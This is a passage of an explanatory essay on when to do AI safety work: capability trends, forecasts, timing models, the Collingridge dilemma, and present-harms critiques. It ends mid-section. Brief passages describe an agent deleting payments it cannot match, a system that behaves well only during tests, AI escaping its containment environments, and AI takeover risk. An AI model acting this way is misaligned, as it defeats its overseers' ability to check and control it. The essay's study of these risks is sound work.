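# When to Do AI Safety and Trustworthiness Work: Before or After Systems Become More Capable

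## What the timing question is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm by making errors that people act on and by taking paid work from writers, artists and musicians. More capable systems may be more dangerous, and people could even lose control of them. Those who want to prevent these harms have limited time and money, so they have to decide which problems to work on now and which to leave until systems are more capable. Starting early gives them more time, but they may spend it on a problem that changes or disappears once better systems arrive. The choice also contributes to a long-running dispute over whether current harms deserve more attention than the control of future systems.

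A small company might use an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to match invoices to payments. The agent might match a month of invoices correctly on Monday, then book one payment twice when someone runs it again on the same files on Tuesday. This kind of inconsistency is common. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs each agent six times on every task in its test set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

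The company has to decide whether to work on the fault now. A new model may remove it in a few months, in which case the staff's work on safeguards will have been wasted. But until then the company pays for wrong bookings, and the next model may do harder work without being any more reliable. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens.

Suppose a small publisher starts making its covers with an image generator and no longer pays the illustrator who used to draw them. A better generator won't help the illustrator, since it would take away more commissions. Waiting might help a legislature design compensation with fewer mistakes, because in a few years economists could say who lost income and how much. But by then the illustrator may have left the trade, and people disagree about how much of such a loss money can repair.

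### The terms

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best, and testers usually measure it by average success on a set of tasks. The invoice agent can match invoices, as it showed on Monday. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how well it withstands small changes in conditions. The agent is not reliable, because it produced two different results from the same files.

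An average score can hide how predictable an agent is. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, while another has an even chance on every task. Their average scores are identical, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and has to check everything the second one does. High scores do not guarantee usable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

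*Trustworthiness* means deserving reliance, which requires honesty, safety and fair treatment of those affected as well as reliability. An image generator that delivers a usable cover every time is reliable, but many people would still call it untrustworthy if its developer trained it on illustrators' pictures without asking them. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the company tells its agent to leave no payment unmatched, and the agent deletes the payments it cannot match, that is a failure of alignment because the agent used its skill to do something nobody wanted.

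*Present harms* are the damage that deployed AI systems already cause, such as the double booking or the lost commission. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some researchers think that chance is very high. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

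*Deferral* means deliberately leaving a problem until more capable systems or better knowledge are available. For example, a company is deferring if it keeps employing a clerk and plans to try agents again next year. If it had never noticed the double booking, it would be neglecting the problem rather than deferring it.

### Importance, order and who does the work

People arguing about timing often treat three questions as one: which problem matters most, which to work on first, and who should do the work.

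The importance of a problem does not settle when to work on it. Two researchers may agree that human extinction outweighs every other harm AI could do. One starts on alignment at once because they expect the research to take decades, while the other waits because they expect that nobody can do useful work on systems that do not exist yet. They disagree about how much an hour of work would achieve now compared with later.

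Let S be the value of solving some problem. Suppose an hour of work today raises the chance of solving it by p, and an hour in ten years would raise that chance by q. The researcher is comparing S × p with S × q. S cancels, so which hour is better depends on p and q, however large the stakes are. The stakes do matter when two different problems compete for the same hour, but even then the smaller problem can reasonably go first if the chance to fix it is about to pass.

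So a problem can matter more than any other and still be one to leave for later.

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when different people have the skills and motive to work on each problem, because both problems can then get attention at the same time. A copyright lawyer who negotiates licences for illustrators would not otherwise be studying the inner workings of neural networks. The engineers who sell the invoice agent will work on its errors to keep their customers, whatever anyone else thinks is most important. People still have to choose which problem comes first when both need the same limited resources, such as a foundation's grants, a legislature's time or a young researcher's first choice of field.

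### How soon "later" may come

Anyone who defers a problem is betting on a date. METR's *time horizon* is the most widely discussed measure of how fast that date is approaching. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance p that an agent completes a task which takes a person time t is

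p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore one that should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the older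 rate and about tenfold at the newer one. At the newer rate, 27 hours in November 2026 would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later.

METR's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are based on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. Because the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, it measures capability much more than reliability. METR gives no 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

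For planning, the doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve.

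The more serious objection is that the trend in METR's chart may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend could still hold for well-specified tasks, but the gap means that a problem requiring AI to do messy, open-ended work may have to wait much longer than the chart suggests.

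Forecasters read this evidence very differently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI had just solved a run of famous problems in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Patel argues that much of AI research can be checked too, because a lab can try an idea and measure whether it makes training more efficient. He expects progress to speed up sharply once AI does that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately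 slows progress, a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team working without AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the compression. In the discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance that AI improves itself explosively within three years at 10 to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, put it above 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep finding large gains from a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too thin to justify high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 10 to 20% chance warrants a serious plan.

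The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners should not pick one of these forecasts, because informed people disagree too much and many of them hold wide ranges themselves. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In August 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the median had not changed and that transformative AI was unlikely but possible within nine months.

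Ord warns against two easy mistakes in responding to such a range. A minister may pick a convenient date because experts call it credible, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for more than a hurried response. Ord wants governments to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would warrant.

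The same reasoning can also justify slow projects. Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have any effect. In the version of his essay published by the research group Forethought, the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years is about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive in that time.

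Deferral is harder to judge with a wide range of possible dates than with a single forecast. If much stronger systems arrive in 2027, the company with the erratic agent will have lost little by waiting, but anyone who put off ten years of necessary research will have no time left to do it. If they arrive in 2040, an illustrator whose legislators waited for better evidence will have gone half a career without a remedy.

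### Four positions

Some people would give most of today's money and attention to the harm that deployed systems already cause. Others would leave much of the safety work until more capable systems exist to study or to help with it. A third group would start work now on aligning future systems, before anyone builds ones that could escape human control. A fourth group rejects the choice and would treat present and future problems as parts of one field.

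## What makes safety work worth more early or late

The four positions differ partly over how much value an hour of safety work gains or loses when someone postpones it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord examined when people should work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He wrote when most researchers thought powerful AI was decades away, and he found one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable.

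### Ord's five effects

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, which means that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she studied the wrong part of it, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She would not be to blame for not knowing this in advance, but in that case she would have achieved more by starting later, when it was clearer what mattered.

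*Course setting* means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and correcting it if not. Suppose a foundation plans to train a hundred specialists in one kind of risk, and a month of study would show that generalists would be more useful. The study is worth most before the first specialist enrols, because all of the training can then benefit from it.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in skill, influence or organisation that takes little to maintain. Someone who finishes a degree at 25 can use it for forty years, compared with perhaps ten if they finish at 55.

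*Growth* means using labour today to get more labour later. Money that earns a few percent a year above inflation will buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can do much better. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that recruits too fast may lose its values or collapse.

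People who think it is too early to work on a distant danger often overlook indirect preparation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of nuclear weapons in *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*. In the 1920s hardly anyone could have worked on them directly, but people could have trained security experts, improved relations between countries and built competent institutions. This work takes decades, so nobody can do it in the five years before a new technology arrives.

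*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must be done one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they have to finish the ninth floor before they can put up the tenth. If research has the same structure, it has to start early enough to leave time for every step. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years would be enough.

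He also guessed that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an early hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and to leave most research on particular risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, give the field academic standing or give a movement something to organise around.

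### When the wait is only a few years

Ord's estimates assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Some forecasters now expect such systems within two or three years, and the effects he estimated have very different sizes over such a short period.

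Growing a movement loses most of its value if advanced AI is three years away instead of 30. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At 10%, a group becomes 17 times as large in 30 years but only 1.3 times as large in three. At 25%, it would grow about 800-fold in 30 years if nothing slowed it, but would only about double in three. Self-improvement also loses value, since a student who starts a four-year doctorate now would finish it too late, though a short course may still be worthwhile.

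Nearsightedness also matters less if dangerous systems arrive in 2028, because they will probably resemble the language models that researchers can already study. Ord made this point in 2026 by comparing 2028 with 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the main AI technologies would be the same. By 2035 other companies might lead, China might have overtaken the West in chips, and the technology itself might be different, since, as he noted, large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

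If early research loses nine tenths of its value at a steady rate over a 30-year wait, it loses about 7% a year, or about a fifth over three years. Nobody has measured the real rate, but Ord's tenfold discount is too steep for a problem that is three years away. Serial depth also becomes more pressing, because there is less time for steps that must be done in order. A short wait therefore shifts the balance from growth and training towards direct research on the problem.

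Slow projects such as Ord's five-year book can still be worthwhile. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. He gives the example of AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

Funders have to choose between spending their money now and letting it grow. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this choice for safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. In another model, from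 *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate was never above 5%, even if AGI arrived early. Because the highest rates differ sevenfold, these models give funders little more than a reason to check whether they are spending too slowly.

### Easier to change before anyone knows what to change

Ord's main reason for waiting is that people will know more later, but by then they may also find it harder to use what they know. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge's own summary of this half of the dilemma, included in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful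 Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Genus and Stirling add that by the time people can see the harms, control has become slow and costly.

A technology gets harder to change because people come to depend on it and defend it. Before publishers used image generators, a legislature could have set rules for training the generators without upsetting many businesses. By the time it can count the commissions artists have lost, publishers will have planned their budgets around cheap covers, and developers will have trained their models on the artists' pictures.

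Governments now face the same problem with AI in general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. In Ord's terms this is course setting, which is worth doing early because so little is known.

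The dilemma is more severe for some harms than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares decades of attempts to manage dangerous technologies. Governments did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but if it emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know what the pollutant does and how to limit it. Governments also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. They had much more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harms that depended on how people would respond to a technology, and with loosely defined technologies. The article lists AI as one of these loosely defined technologies.

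AI can cause both familiar and unfamiliar harms. Accountants knew about duplicate payments long before AI agents started paying invoices, and illustrators lost work to cheaper methods before image generators existed. People can act on these harms without first working out everything AI will do. Nobody has lost control of a system more capable than humanity, so there is much less experience to guide work on preventing that. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for many present harms than for distant ones.

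Acting late can also work. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up, and the air in many places still improved. The article notes that this approach only succeeds if the environment can recover, with no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Anyone who wants to deal with AI the same way has to argue that its harms are reversible too.

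Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling describe his advice to keep several options open and to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. He preferred systems with many small units to systems that depended on a few large ones. A legislature that followed this advice might give illustrators a right to payment for three years and then review it. If it had misjudged who was losing income, it could fix the mistake before too many people relied on the rule.

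### The safety tax

Ord and Collingridge both expect people to understand the future problem better as it approaches. With AI, earlier systems may also change how hard the later problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about timing since 2015, describes this with the idea of a safety tax. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the tax as what developers have to invest to keep a dangerous technology safe, which can rise or fall as the technology becomes more powerful. Developers have in effect solved the problem if the tax eventually falls close to zero, but they have to keep investing in safety if it stays high.

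*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) mainly argues that AI can change both the safety tax, which is the extra investment needed to keep AI systems safe, and people's ability to make that investment, because AI can help with research and negotiation. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, developers will have to invest more to keep the next systems safe, but if it speeds up safety research more, they can invest less. AI might also help companies and governments reach agreements, which would make large investments in safety easier because no company would fall behind by making them alone.

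The order in which these abilities arrive therefore matters. A tool that helps rival companies check each other's promises would be very useful a year before the most dangerous period and might be useless a year after it. People who build such tools now are changing the problem that others will face, as well as preparing for it.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first AI systems about as capable as people. Such systems could not easily gain power of their own or secretly run a leading AI laboratory, and the companies that built them would still have far more physical power. He also expects a low tax for very advanced superintelligence, because well-tested methods for making smarter systems safe should exist by then. He expects the tax to be highest in between, for systems moderately beyond human ability, because automated capability research could easily get far ahead of safety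 research, partly because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety.

He is not very confident about where the peak lies, but if he is right, people should start building political support now for the high tax of the middle period. They should also keep working on the safety of early AGI. Those systems may have a low tax, but they bring the first serious risk, and nobody can go back and deal with it later.

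### Why work for an early deadline cannot wait

When it is unclear whether powerful AI will arrive in three years or in thirty, there seems to be good reason to prepare for the early case first, even if it is less likely. Only the people working now can help if it arrives in three years, while thirty years would leave plenty of time to prepare.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument into a model, partly in reply to Ord. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in the following 50. Because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total resources x devoted to it. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, so if total resources are ten times as large, each extra hour is worth a tenth as much.

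With S for soon and L for later, the value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, yet by their estimates an hour of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much.

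This calculation leaves out the possibility that work today attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt assumed this in a second model, so an early boost kept compounding until the deadline. The ratio then fell to 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models. He had only five to eight estimates of each ratio, and they varied so much that one person's numbers could reverse the result.

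In 2015, "soon" meant before 2035, and many forecasters now consider that far more likely than his colleagues did. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give a ratio of 15 and the second a ratio of 3. But many more people now work on the early case, so each adds less.

Forethought agrees that short timelines are more neglected and probably carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it preserves is better. Its researchers therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

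Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* includes two researchers' separate estimates of the value of the future, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. One gives 0.21 for a 2027 timeline and 0.27 for 2035, and the other gives 0.044 and 0.068. The first researcher's estimates are four to five times the second's, but both rate 2035 higher, by 29% and 54% respectively. A very early date would make it more likely that a few people seize most of the world's power, while a very late one would make it more likely that authoritarian governments lead in AI. By these estimates, and leaving aside how likely each date is, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

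Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well manage this. Funders probably cannot, since they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. With more time, they could support new organisations and perhaps pay for AI workers. Forethought tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for about 2045. It acknowledges that it might have ranked the dates differently if it had made the estimates on another day.

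Some work for a late deadline cannot wait. According to Forethought, student outreach, support for junior politicians and building a strong AI safety field in China may take many years to pay off. To produce results by 2035, this work has to start long before then. Work for an early deadline is somewhat more flexible, since the research community it creates can turn to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive.

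### A worked example

A simple formula can bring several of these considerations together. Suppose that solving a problem brings a benefit B, and that the problem does harm h every year until someone solves it. A team can work on it now or wait T years. If it acts now, the expected value is

q(B + hT)

where q is the chance that its work fits the problem. If it waits, the expected value is

s × q' × m × B

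where s is the chance that there will still be time, q' is the chance that the later work fits, and m is the gain from better tools. Nearsightedness makes q smaller than q'. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to lower s, because an obvious problem may be too costly to fix.

As an illustration, suppose B = 100, s = 0.8, q' = 0.9 and m = 2, so waiting yields 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 × 100 = 144. The team has a 30% chance of doing work that fits a distant problem, which causes no harm yet. It has a 90% chance of doing work that fits a present problem, which causes 50 units of harm a year for the two years the team would otherwise wait.

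| Case | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant problem, s = 0.8 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 144 | Wait |
| Present problem, s = 0.8 | 0.9 × (100 + 50 × 2) = 180 | 144 | Act |
| Distant problem, s = 0.1 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 18 | Act |

The team should act on the present problem now because of the harm it would do while they waited for improved tools. Without that harm, acting now would yield only 90 units, and waiting would be better. Acting now and waiting are equally good when the harm is 30 units a year. An invoice agent might do less harm than that if it makes one cheap mistake a month, and much more if it regularly pays suppliers twice.

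For the distant problem, the decision depends on whether there will still be time to do the work later. Waiting is better if s is above one sixth, regardless of the size of B.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It treats acting and waiting as mutually exclusive, though a team could run a small study now and use the results to raise q' later. It also assumes that an early solution lasts. If the invoice company's safeguards only work until the next model arrives, they prevent two years of harm, worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and someone still has to find a lasting solution. The temporary fix may still be worthwhile if the company can afford both.

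Waiting also has to bring enough improvement to be worth the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how long to delay launching superintelligence while safety research makes it less dangerous. It counts only the interests of people alive today, some of whom would die of age and disease during the delay. In its model, a short delay is best when safety progress is very fast, because most of the danger soon disappears, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. The best delay is longest at rates in between, though never launching is best if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves. Similarly, a team that postpones safety research because it expects better tools should estimate how much better they will be by the time it plans to start.

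Serial depth can reduce s to zero. For example, a research programme might have four stages of six months each. The researchers develop a test for deception in an AI system, use it to find out how the deception arises, change the training, and observe the retrained system in use. Each stage needs the results of the one before, so the programme takes 24 months. If the dangerous system arrives in 18 months, they will have finished only three stages.

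With ten times as many people, the researchers could try more ideas within each stage and make each stage more likely to succeed, but the fourth stage would still begin on the day the system arrived. If they had 42 months, they could wait 18 months before starting and finish just in time, but two years would be too long to wait. To fit all four stages into 18 months, they would have to shorten each to four and a half months. AI systems that do some of the research might make that possible, but the last stage may still take six months because some failures need that long to appear.

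## The case for dealing with present harms first

Those who would deal with present harms first argue that a harmful AI system already in use keeps doing damage while people wait for better tools. This consideration decided the worked example above. Many who hold this view also believe that talk about human extinction draws attention and money away from the damage AI is doing now.

### Known victims and checkable remedies

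Present harms have victims who can come forward. Matthew Butterick, a writer, programmer and lawyer whose works AI companies had used as training data, learned of this in 2022 and devised the first set of lawsuits against the practice. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 such cases in the United States. A judge in one of these cases can ask which books a company copied and what a licence would have cost. A regulator who wants to prevent a future loss of control over AI has no claimant to question and must rely on forecasts.

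People can also check whether a remedy for a present harm works. The company with the erratic invoice agent can count double bookings before and after it adds a safeguard. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how AI affects people's rights, studied how language models handled recent elections in Germany and Switzerland. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that the models' safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. Developers can fix that fault, and AlgorithmWatch can check the models again at the next election. But a team that designs a way to control superintelligence can test it only on weaker systems, so the team may work for years before learning whether the method works.

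Someone can accept all this and still think that extinction would be far worse than a wrong answer about a candidate.

### How the position developed

The position took much of its current form in 2023. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several heads of AI companies signed it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They believed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that if the executives thought their existing or next systems might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres.

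Lazar and his co-authors wanted to start with dangers already visible, such as growing inequality and governments and companies using AI to limit people's freedom. They asked how anyone could have "confidence in our ability to address risks from future AI" without first doing the hard work on existing ones.

A few weeks later, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued for deferring the extinction problem. They pointed out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. Before a superintelligent system could do without people, someone would have to automate mines, power stations, factories and transport. At each of these steps, people could see the danger growing and intervene. The authors compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which everyone knows is possible but governments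 spend relatively little on. They thought some research on the extinction risk was worthwhile, as long as it did not come before many more pressing problems.

Events have weakened this version of the argument. It was based on the assumption that dangerous systems were a long way off, but some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Some of the dangers are also no longer hypothetical. Butterick considers most extinction scenarios unhelpful science fiction, but accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of the environments that should contain them. And an AI system would not need to automate any mines before causing a catastrophe by mistake or with a malicious person's help.

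Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that people discuss AGI as if it were certain to arrive, so governments ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They would treat its arrival as one possible outcome that policy can promote or prevent. Their case does not depend on AGI being far off. They also want people affected by AI to have more say, and they are developing assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights.

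They expect this work to be useful later too, because it should "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". This is plausible, since a regulator that investigates unfair hiring software needs legal powers to inspect a model, staff who can test it and a way to make the developer change it. It would need the same things to deal with a more dangerous system. But the comparison of past technologies in the UCLA Law Review, described above, found that governments handle familiar harms much better than new kinds. An agency with ten years' experience of discrimination cases might still not recognise a system that behaves well only during tests.

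Loi and colleagues also suggest that neglecting present harms could lead to catastrophe. Violations of rights may erode democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that cannot cooperate may be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They acknowledge that their wider claim, that people who worry about the far future overlook such routes, needs empirical research. Nobody has measured how likely each step is, so their argument is speculative in much the same way as the arguments they criticise.

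### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want to strengthen institutions, but they expect more from AI than many critics do. They call it a transformative technology and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. A drug that AI discovers in a week still has to go through years of clinical trials. They see alignment as only one of many defences against AI's risks, and resilience as the most neglected.

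Kapoor and Narayanan discuss resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Their main example is the early internet, when self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. The solution was to make software harder to attack, without restricting access to computers. Developers paid people who reported flaws, automated their testing and got better at distributing fixes. For years, anyone has been able to get tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and these tools have mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

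Proponents of this approach want governments to help protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which cannot easily afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI system still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can also screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous substances. These measures help even if the attacker never used AI.

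This is a strong argument for anyone unsure about timing, because better hospital security is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2045, and most of it does not require foreseeing what future systems will look like. The main alternative is to keep most people from getting access to dangerous capabilities, which Kapoor and Narayanan think would work for a few months at most before freely available models catch up. They blame politics for the neglect of resilience. A president can act alone to restrict a few companies, whereas resilience requires a legislature, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a similar imbalance, with ambitious plans for building and aligning AI but little discussion of how society will absorb it.

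The neglect may be ending. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans that include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures and cyber defence for organisations with few resources.

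Resilience does not help if too few people and institutions survive a disaster to recover from it. It also offers little to people whose work AI replaces. Kapoor and colleagues plan to study disruption in the labour market, but they criticise those who aim to protect existing professions from change, so an illustrator who wants the law to preserve commissions may find them unsympathetic.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

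In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. Within days Ball (2026) published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Such complaints have been common since 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

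Some critics think the distraction serves the AI industry. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Loi and colleagues add that a company can fund research on superintelligence without threatening its current business, whereas action on present harms could cost it money. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) warns that exaggerating AI's powers also encourages hospitals and armies to trust it too much.

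Richards and colleagues gave the clearest account of how concern about extinction would distract from present AI harms. A legislature can pass only so many laws a year, researchers and funders have limited resources, and people tend to worry about what others worry about. This means that attention to extinction must displace something, but not necessarily attention to present harms. A newspaper story about extinction might replace one about football, and it might also make readers more curious about AI's other effects.

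Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

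Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms (first experiment), how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be (second experiment), or all three (third experiment).

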